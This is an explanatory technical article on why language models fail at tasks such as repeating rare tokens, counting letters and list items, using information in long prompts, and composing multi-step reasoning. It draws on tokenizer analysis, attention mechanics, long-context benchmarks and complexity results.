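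A tester without access to a model's weights can still ask it to repeat suspicious strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of them, and some then couldn't distinguish their wrong output from the original. Claude 2.1 also had problems with a few strings, but Claude 3, which seems to have a different tokenizer, had none. Such failures can also reveal a model's origins. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits earlier indications that Mistral had built it from a Llama 2 model.

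### What gpt-oss suggests about OpenAI's data

GPT-5 shares its tokenizer with gpt-oss-120b, so an independent analysis in September 2025 could use gpt-oss-120b's public weights to help find weak spots in GPT-5. In one example, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and instead wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model had evidently learned some of the token's meaning in training, but it couldn't reproduce the token.

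In gpt-oss, about 936 token embeddings had a norm near 2, while the highest norms were above 200. Nearly all of the low-norm tokens were reserved special tokens or bytes that don't occur in valid text. This is expected, because weight decay should shrink the embeddings of tokens the model never trains on. Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had some of the highest norms among non-English tokens, which suggests that the model did train on them.

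The analyst therefore asked GPT-5 and several other OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens and name the language, four times each. A model receives only the token's number, so it can't work out the meaning from the characters and must have learned it in training to translate correctly. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the tokens and wrong all four times for 19. Claude 4, the control, translated all of them correctly.

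GPT-5 translated some of the tokens reliably, which strongly suggests that those phrases occurred somewhere in its training data. OpenAI may not have trained on the websites themselves, because GitHub, where programmers share code, hosts lists of phrases for content filters to block, and these contain many of the same strings. GPT-5 was also more likely to translate a token correctly if it had more search results on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45), but such phrases are probably more common elsewhere on the web too. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, because a token may have occurred a few times in the training data without the model learning it. The high norms remain unexplained. They don't distinguish the tokens GPT-5 could translate from those it couldn't, and OpenAI has not published the weight-decay settings that would help to interpret them.

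### Do tokens explain the strawberry error?

Language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. The popular explanation is that the tokenizer gives the model chunks of text instead of individual letters. If so, the way a word is split should affect how accurately the model counts its letters.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this by asking seven non-reasoning models questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters and telling them to answer with only a number. The table shows the average accuracy and how strongly correct answers correlated with three properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which accuracy falls as the property increases.

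| Task | Accuracy | Number of tokens | Word length | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | −0.05 | −0.21 | – |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | −0.14 | −0.38 | – |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens had little effect on counting errors, which depended more on the length of the word and, when models counted one letter, on how often that letter occurred. Finding a letter's position was harder, and errors there did depend on how the word was split into tokens. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, the length of the token containing the letter was the strongest predictor of errors in both position tasks. Long tokens save computing time, but they appear to make a letter's position harder to identify.

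These correlations can't show whether tokenization causes counting errors, because every word reached the models as tokens. A better test is to give a model the same text with each letter as its own token, which is possible because the vocabulary also contains single characters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Broken Tokens?*, and the model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. Grouping letters into tokens therefore explains some of the errors, but most remained when every letter had its own token.

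Rabe and colleagues instead changed the model, training a network of about 800 million parameters whose token embeddings also encoded each token's characters and their positions. It counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for an ordinary network trained on the same data. Neither network could write a word backwards, and both usually copied it unchanged, so encoding the characters was not enough to enable the network to reverse them.

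### How much do unusual splits matter?

Three models kept most of their performance on 20 benchmarks when Zheng and colleagues split words in unusual ways, which suggests that the models don't depend heavily on the usual splits for ordinary tasks. When they cut words at random into smaller tokens than usual, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When they split words into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

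This robustness comes from post-training, mostly from SFT. When given a prompt in single characters, base models produced misspelled nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and post-trained models both process the unusual tokens as if they were spelling mistakes. A base model continues the text in the same style, mistakes included, whereas SFT trains a model to treat the question and the answer as separate turns.

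The usual splits may still reduce accuracy somewhat. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, scored how badly the tokenizer had broken up the words in each test question. They compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong, for four models on seven tasks. With their most successful scoring formulas, the questions answered wrongly had significantly worse splits in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The researchers claim only a correlation and call tokenization a weak cause. Even the claim of a weak cause may be too strong, because byte-pair encoding keeps common words whole and breaks up rare ones, which are harder for other reasons.

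In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed some of the words in news articles and asked open models to replace only those words. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, the model wrote the same word again but with different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call these "phantom edits" and argue that the model treats the new tokens as a new word.

The brackets may be a simpler explanation. In Gemma 3 4B, about 72% of the phantom edits swapped one token for another, mostly versions of the same word with and without a leading space. A word directly after a bracket has no space in front of it, so a model that copies the word and drops the bracket has to use the version with a leading space. Ayoobi and colleagues also found that most models made more real replacements once the sampling program blocked the tokens behind the phantom edits. But blocking those tokens also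 prevents the model from copying the word, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

The clearest evidence that token splits can cause errors comes from arithmetic. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Each group's place value then depends on how many digits the number has. Zheng and colleagues instead grouped the digits from the right, as commas do, into 8, 492, 079 and 913. Accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, with the same weights and questions.

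The evidence for languages other than English is thinner. Languages with many word endings need more tokens for the same word. The forms of the German adjective *hoch* ("high") take up 19 tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary. When Rabe and colleagues added spelling to the embeddings, their model's score on KMMLU, a Korean multiple-choice exam, rose from 13.1% to 29.8%. But guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the gain is weak evidence that the model understood more Korean.

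### Counting a list of words

Models often miscount the words in a list, even though the task doesn't require any spelling. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) had seven models count the items in the same 1,300 lists, each 3 to 15 items long. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

All seven models did better at counting lists of random strings than the other lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each random string took about four times as many tokens. This contradicts the idea that breaking items into more tokens makes counting harder. The random strings were also easier to tell apart, though, so the result doesn't rule out every effect of the input.

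Counting accuracy can drop abruptly as a list grows. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on all 20 lists of ten common words but on only one of the 20 lists with eleven, where it tended to answer 12. Another common explanation for counting errors is that softmax attention weights are shared among all the items, so each item gets less as the list grows, but that should make accuracy decline steadily. The models also favored different wrong answers. Qwen often replaced odd numbers with nearby even ones, Llama 3.1 70B usually answered too low, and OLMo's errors clustered on a few middling numbers. These preferences resemble the effect of output probability, but how often a number appeared in a sample of OLMo's training documents did not predict accuracy for lists of eight or more items.

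Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether the networks still held the correct count internally by fitting a linear formula that predicts the length of the list from the vector at the point where the answer begins. When a network's answer was wrong, the formula still recovered the right number 85–96% of the time, against about 7% when they shuffled the labels. Much of the error therefore seems to arise late, when the network turns its internal information into an output token. This is not certain, because the formula may pick out information that the last step of the network cannot use.

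Models that make the same error don't necessarily need the same repair. Gemma 2 27B shares Qwen's bias toward even numbers, but reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block corrected only about 5% of its errors on odd-length lists, compared with 20–25% in two Qwen models. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the change fixed 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

Prompting the models to list the items one by one before giving the count worked much better. With this prompt, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B were right at least 97% of the time. Spelling out a word before counting its letters should help in the same way, because each letter then gets its own token.

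Reasoning models can take such steps without a special prompt, but training on reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will. Ait Hou and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. It still favored even numbers and scored only 45% on common words, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. The six more recent models in the study of nudge susceptibility counted letters almost without error at a high reasoning setting, but that test didn't include questions about positions within a word, which the CharBench models did worst on.

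## Why does the position of information in a prompt change the answer?

Moving a fact from the start of a long prompt to the middle can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This is partly because of how the transformer handles position and length. The causal mask, which hides later tokens, favors early text. The position encoding can fail at distances the model never trained on, and softmax spreads attention more thinly as the text grows.

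### Early tokens have more routes to the answer

The causal mask lets the first token influence every later token but prevents later tokens from influencing it, and this advantage grows with each layer.

If each token in a three-token text divides its attention equally among itself and any tokens before it, then after one layer each token contributes a third of the last token's vector. The first token also contributes half of the second token's vector, which the last token draws on in the next layer. After two layers, the first token therefore accounts for 61% of the last token's vector, the second for 28% and the last for 11%. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

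Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the same happens with unequal weights. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every early token can still influence later ones. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100%, regardless of the text. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't prevent it.

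The proof covers attention alone. In a real transformer, each layer adds its correction to the vector it received, so a token keeps some of its own information. Suppose half of each new vector in the example comes from attention and half from the old vector. After two layers, the last token gets 32% of its information from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from itself, so the middle token has the least influence.

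Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied this idea to ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much attention contributed in each layer and used the results to predict how strongly each position influences the next token. They checked the predictions by measuring how much small changes to each input embedding changed that token's probability. The influence was often U-shaped, high at both ends of the text. On average, the predicted influence was off by 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for a calculation based on attention alone. However, most of these texts were only 256 tokens long, and the researchers did not test whether low influence in the middle leads to wrong answers.

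Where answers appear in the training data also matters. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up the label of one of eight items, then tested them on pairs of sequences that differed only in the position of the right answer. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere during training, the networks favored early positions, and networks with more layers did so more strongly. Accuracy dipped in the middle only when the answer was always first or last in training. Articles that open with their main point and end with a conclusion might have a similar effect on large models, but the experiment doesn't test this.

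The mask may also help explain why reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change the answer, an example of the order bias that Song and colleagues describe.

### Distances the model never trained on

Most open models represent word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane and turns the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair number i, counting from zero, turns by

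θᵢ = Θ^(−2i/d)

radians per token, where d is the length of the key and Θ is a constant, typically between 10,000 and 1 million. When the network multiplies a query at position t by a key at position s, only the difference between the angles, (t − s)θᵢ, affects the score. Attention therefore depends on the distance between two tokens, not on where in the text they are. In practice, according to *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026), models cope reliably only with distances that occurred in training.

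This happens because some pairs turn very slowly. With keys of 64 entries and a constant of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a circle about every 6 tokens, but the slowest needs about 47,000. During training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair never turns more than 63 degrees, so it always raises the score of a query and key that pointed the same way before the rotation. At a distance of 23,600 tokens it has turned 180 degrees, and the same match lowers the score. *Beyond Real* (2025) identifies such unseen negative values as a reason models fail on texts longer than those in training.

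The slow pairs may be especially important for finding relevant text. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that Gemma 7B uses the fastest pairs to attend to particular relative positions but relies much more on the slowest ones, probably to carry meaning. The paper also disputes the common belief that rotary encoding is useful mainly because it weakens attention to distant tokens. Wu and colleagues derive such a weakening, but only for queries and keys that already point in similar directions, and the effect is small.

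This mechanism predicts a breakdown at a particular length. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports such a breakdown in several models run on texts of 20,000 tokens. The models' predictions failed once the text was longer than their training sequences.

One remedy is position interpolation, which divides all positions by a constant. For example, dividing by 8 fits 65,536 positions into the range covered by training on 8,192-token sequences. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that attention scores can explode at distances absent from training but remain stable when interpolation keeps distances within the trained range.

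### Attention thins out as the text grows

Even at familiar distances, a longer text gives the relevant token more competition. Suppose one token contains the answer and its attention score, or logit, is 5 higher than the score of every other token. Among n tokens, softmax gives it a weight of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

This comes to 60% among 100 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. To keep 60% among 10,000 tokens, the lead would have to grow from 5 to 9.6. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) derives the general rule that the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

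Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must eventually spread out as the number of items grows if the attention scores stay within fixed limits, as they do in a standard transformer. They also trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. It focused on the right item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

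A lead of 5 is reasonable for an average head. When two Gemma models processed about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. But the widest gap was 32.7, and a lead that large would single out one token among billions.

The calculation assumes that the lead stays the same at every length, but some developers multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified model and found that this factor should grow with the logarithm of the length. If it grows more slowly, the tokens' vectors become alike, and if it grows faster, the tokens stop exchanging information. They see this as justifying the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending the context window. With such scaling, a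 lead of 5 among 100 tokens becomes 10 among 10,000, because the logarithm doubles. The relevant token then gets 69% of the attention.

Another simplification is that all the other tokens have the same low score. Real documents contain near misses, and *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right amount of scaling depends on how many tokens score close to the top. Near misses also affect accuracy. In *UNREAL* (2026), the prompt always contained the right passage, and the researchers added either random passages or ones that a search had retrieved as relevant to the question. The search results lowered accuracy more, and the difference grew as they added more passages. A tester who pads a prompt with random text may therefore underestimate the problem.

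The example also has only one head in one layer. Some layers of gpt-oss-120b attend only to the last 128 tokens, and there a token with a lead of 5 keeps at least 54% of the attention if it is among them. Even 1.5% of the attention may be enough if the contributions of the irrelevant tokens largely cancel out. We can therefore predict from dilution that accuracy will fall with length, and perhaps that instructions will lose force in long conversations, but we can't predict how fast either will happen.

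### Why the first token gets so much attention

Models often give most of their attention to the first token, even if it only marks the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues call such a token an attention sink. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first few tokens, so training can easily turn them into sinks.

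To save memory, Xiao and colleagues had Llama 2 13B keep the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens while it processed a book. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, was 5,158, so it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their content.

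An attention sink changes the output very little. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has an unusually short value vector, so even a large attention weight on it adds little to the result. Heavy attention to the first token therefore doesn't mean that the model relies on the first word of the prompt.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep tokens from mixing so much that their vectors become nearly the same. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, which leaves the current token's vector almost unchanged. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the start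 marker.

If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the start marker at least 80% of their attention, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token sequences and much more common in those trained on longer ones. This experiment is better evidence than the Llama comparison, because the Llama models may differ in more than size.

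Sinks also make one kind of failure easy to predict. Software can ruin the output of a model that otherwise works well by omitting the start marker or cutting off the start of a long conversation. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the marker always in first place and then left it out, the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The trained term in gpt-oss-120b's softmax should reduce this dependence on the first tokens, because it does the same job as a sink. Xiao and colleagues tried a fixed term instead, and their small model still needed its initial tokens.

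### Tests that need more than matching words

The best-known position effect is named after *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues found that models retrieved information less accurately from the middle of a long input than from either end. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to test current models for the effect but doesn't show that they have it.

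A popular test from the same year, called needle in a haystack, hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that the task does not represent real work well. The question also often repeats words from the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching them.

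NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", is a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues that avoids such overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the model must identify which character has been to Dresden from a hidden sentence about Yuki living next to the Semper Opera House. To answer, it has to connect the opera house with the city. Without shared words, the relevant tokens probably have a smaller lead in attention score, so dilution should do more damage.

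*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models on NoLiMa and a question-answering task. The table shows percent accuracy at different prompt lengths, measured in thousands of tokens.

| Model and task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | – |
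| Qwen2.5 7B, question answering | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | – |
| Qwen3 4B, question answering | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 69.8 |

Between 4K and 32K, both models lost more than half of their NoLiMa score but only about a tenth of their question-answering score. Both did badly on NoLiMa even at 4K, so length isn't the only difficulty. The paper's method, which adjusts the rotary encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5 7B's score to 56.5% at 4K and 29.1% at 32K. Position encoding therefore seems to be part of the problem, but the improved model still lost nearly half its score as the prompt grew. The frontier models of 2026 are much larger and may do far better, so these percentages can't be used to estimate their accuracy.

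*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to prompts of up to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens of English. The model must cite the sentences that support its answer, which helps distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on the text. Some prompts also include a second sentence that contradicts general knowledge, so the model can answer correctly only by following the prompt.

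### The context window and the usable length

A model's advertised context window doesn't indicate how accurate the model is at that length. The usable length depends on the task and on how much accuracy loss the tester accepts. Suppose a model must keep at least 85% of the accuracy it has at 4K tokens. By that standard, Qwen2.5 7B is usable up to 32K for question answering but only up to 8K for NoLiMa. Qwen3 4B also reaches 32K for question answering, but on NoLiMa it already falls below the threshold at 8K.

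A model may also find the right passage and still answer worse because the prompt is long, as *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues. A tester can check this by asking the same question twice, once with only the relevant passage in the prompt and once with the full text. Shortening the prompt can help. On LOFT, another long-context benchmark, the UNREAL researchers got better results from a few selected passages than from the full text, and this held for every number of passages they tried.

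### What newer training and designs have changed

Training on long documents can remove the problem of unfamiliar distances, at least up to the new training length. In the rotary example above, extending training to 65,536 tokens, as Olmo 3 did, would turn even the slowest pair through more than a full circle, so the model would have seen every angle. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) calls further pretraining on longer texts a simple way to improve long-context performance for developers who have enough computing power. Training on longer texts doesn't remove the mask's bias toward early tokens, but experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that varying the answer's position in the training data could prevent a dip in the middle.

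Hybrid models replace some attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) describes converting Qwen3 1.7B into such a model. One version scored 95.5% on a needle-in-a-haystack test at 4K tokens and 80.9% at 128K. The design also multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the position, and the model handled longer texts much worse without it. This is good evidence that a different design can greatly reduce how much accuracy falls with length, but only on a test that models can often pass by matching words.

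Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. The short windows in gpt-oss-120b and Olmo 3 are a simple form of it and limit dilution because attention is divided among fewer tokens. But information from distant tokens then has to pass through the layers with full attention or travel in several steps. Barbero and colleagues note that researchers don't yet understand these trade-offs well.

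Fluent output over a long text is weak evidence that a model can use all of it. Xiao and colleagues got several older models to predict text stably over 4 million tokens by keeping only the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. Because this method discards everything in between, a model can continue a long conversation smoothly after losing a fact from the first hour.

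## Which problems need more steps than one pass through the network allows?

A model can have every relevant fact in its prompt and still fail because combining the facts takes too many steps. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each works on the results of the one below. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. The model can get more steps in sequence only by writing a token, which starts another pass.

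A network can count the heads in a hundred coin tosses in a few steps by processing all the tosses at once. Following a ball hidden under one of five cups through a hundred swaps is harder, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. They proved that circuits of a fixed depth can reproduce a single pass through any transformer if they also include threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Complexity theorists call the set of problems that such circuits can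 solve TC⁰.

A transformer that answers in one pass therefore can't give exact solutions to problems outside TC⁰. Under conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody has proved, these problems include solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a string fits a given grammar.

The proof also assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most about log n bits, which is realistic because real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. More importantly, the result applies only to inputs that are "large enough", and the proof doesn't specify how large. A transformer may solve short cases easily and get most of the long ones right. The result also doesn't apply once a model uses its own output as input.

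*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the number of layers needed for some of these problems grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The cup game suggests why. Swaps 1 and 2 can be combined into one rearrangement of the cups, and so can swaps 3 and 4. Repeatedly combining neighbors in this way reduces a hundred swaps to a single rearrangement in seven rounds. Any fixed number of layers is still too few once the input is long enough.

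### What a chain of thought adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the length of the input. The middle column gives a rough number for an input of 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | Example | What the transformer can solve |
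|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Slightly more at best, with no useful example known |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Any task that updates one of a fixed set of states at each token, such as the cup game |
| Proportional to n² | 1 million | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Varies | Every problem that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

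The positive results hold for an idealized transformer that splits attention evenly among the highest-scoring tokens, doesn't let a token attend to itself, and has a slightly more flexible normalization step than real models. The results also show only that suitable weights exist. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* that training may never find them.

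Gaitonde and colleagues also studied how written notes can make up for a short context window. In their artificial language, each text comes from a branching tree of colors in which every branch must differ in color from its parent, and the text lists only the colors at the tips. Transformers with short windows wrote sequences that looked right locally but could not have come from any valid tree. When they also kept notes in a small working memory, they wrote valid sequences. This memory needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

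### How many steps fit into one pass

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 reasoned less accurately when a problem required more operations that depend on each other. Merrill and Sabharwal cite this as an early sign that long chains of operations lead to errors.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the limit in small transformers. The network received a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and had to give their combined effect. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. If the usual conjectures hold, no network with a fixed number of layers can do noticeably better than that in one pass once the list is long enough.

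Networks with two layers correctly tracked about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations tracked. He and colleagues had given these networks the correct intermediate result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the limit.

Networks trained to write down the result after every rotation solved every list tested, up to 128 rotations long. When He and colleagues replaced these written results with filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Filler tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, but they don't carry results from one pass to the next.

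The team then described the same task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. A lack of layers can't explain this, because a two-layer network trained for the task could track eight rotations. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on two easier versions that a shallow network can solve in principle. The theory sets an upper limit on what a model can do in one pass, but a general-purpose model may fail on problems well within that limit.

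He and colleagues also removed the chains of thought from four open reasoning models on mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13–33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, so the models seem to produce the final answer mostly by finding the sentence that contains it. Some of the drop from removing the chains may have occurred because the models rarely had to answer after a block of filler in training.

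The limit matters most for products that answer without a chain of thought. Jev, a model announced in September 2026, returns a probability for each possible answer after a single pass. Its developer intends it for jobs such as sorting and routing messages, which one pass should be able to handle. It could only guess the result of a long list of rotations, however much training it had.

### Predicting which facts a model will fail to combine

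Models can fail even on questions that take only two steps. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, asked models for facts such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Llama 3.2 3B got about 78% of these questions wrong, even though the test included only questions whose two parts it could answer separately.

Superposition means a network represents more features than its vectors have entries, so the features' directions overlap. An ideal decoder could still separate the features, because only a few are active at a time. Lu and colleagues suspect that real networks decode less well and lose information when two features with similar directions are active together. If so, the angle between two concepts' directions should help predict whether the model can combine them.

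For the birth-year question, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on "author of *1984*" and on "birth year of George Orwell", and record the vector at the last token of each in a chosen layer.
2. Subtract from each vector the average for questions of its type, which would otherwise dominate the comparison.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and ignore its sign.

A cosine near 0 means that the vectors are almost at right angles, and the model should combine the facts reliably. A value near 1 predicts trouble. If a task involves several vectors a₁, a₂ and so on, Lu and colleagues compute

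interference = maxᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where k is the number of vectors. For each vector, the formula adds up its overlaps with all the others and divides by k, and the largest result counts. With two vectors it is half the cosine, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6, have an interference of 0.3.

Lu and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, small networks trained from scratch had to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In the second, larger models answered the two-part questions. In the third, models recalled facts in ten languages other than English. Here the method compared the vector for the English version of a fact with directions typical of text in the other language, so it could predict which facts a model would get wrong in Spanish, for example, before anyone translated the questions. The table shows the item-by-item correlation between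 interference and correct answers.

| Setting | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Small networks that made enough errors to analyze | −0.04 to −0.28 |
| Two-part questions | Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.15 to −0.21 |
| Facts in ten languages | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 (Chinese) to −0.29 (Dutch) |

These correlations are weak. A value of −0.21 means that interference accounts for about 4% of the variation between right and wrong answers. Lu and colleagues also report much stronger correlations, of almost 0.9, for the two-part questions, but these compare average accuracy across groups of questions with similar interference. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. The method can therefore help a tester choose which of many thousands of combinations to try first, but it is a poor guide to how the model will do on any single one.

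The commands are a useful check because the full training data is known. In 11 of 13 cases, interference predicted errors better than how often the concepts appeared or how often they appeared together.

The method also needs more than the phrase "without seeing inputs" in the ICML title suggests. The tester must have access to the model's internal vectors, which rules out closed models. Lu and colleagues chose the layer by checking predictions against the model's actual answers on a tenth of the data. The tester also has to know that the author is George Orwell to write the second question. Finally, the method needs step 2, without which the correlation for Llama 3.2 3B on two-part questions went from −0.21 to +0.18.

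An open model's vectors might help predict a closed model's errors. Lu and colleagues trained 75 small networks on the same commands from different random starting points and found that a network's own vectors predicted its errors only slightly better than the other networks' vectors did. They didn't test whether predictions carry over between models with different training data.

### How errors add up over many steps

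If a model first writes "George Orwell", it only has to answer two questions that it can answer separately. But every written step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the answer, then the chance of getting every step right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, for 50 steps and 37% for 100. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance for 50 steps rises to 95%, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes success on long tasks much more likely.

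*The Illusion of Thinking*, a disputed 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.003% with ten. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even if the model is just as good at each move as it was on smaller puzzles.

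Critics objected that the models had to write out every move, which made some puzzles too long for the output limit. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, so no model could have passed them. These objections explain part of the result, but the models also failed with ten disks, which would take only about 10,000 tokens.

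Real errors are rarely independent. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a system that combines several results, each 90% accurate. If they are all wrong on the same problems, the combined answer is still right 90% of the time. If there are ten results, each wrong on a different 10% of problems, the combined answer is never right. By the same reasoning, 50 steps with 99% accuracy could give anything from 50% to 99%, and the 61% applies only if errors are independent.

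The error rate per step can also rise as the task gets longer. With a chain of thought, Qwen3 32B solved 62% of He and colleagues' problems with four rotations. If its error rate per rotation had stayed constant, it would have solved 38% of those with eight and 24% of those with twelve. It solved 29% of those with eight, and no model solved more than 7.5% of the problems at any greater length. This may be because old results interfere with new ones. Song and colleagues describe evidence that earlier information disrupts models' retrieval of later updates much more than it disrupts people's.

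Self-correction can keep an error from spoiling the answer. If a model with a 1% error rate per step repairs 80% of its mistakes, the rate drops to 0.2%, and the chance of getting 50 steps right rises from 61% to 90%. The gain is smaller if the check repeats the original mistake, for example because the model misread the question both times, or if it changes steps that were right. The limit that He and colleagues proved also applies to a checker working in one pass. It can check a chain whose steps each follow easily from a few earlier ones, but if the chain skips a long calculation, the checker would have to do that calculation itself.

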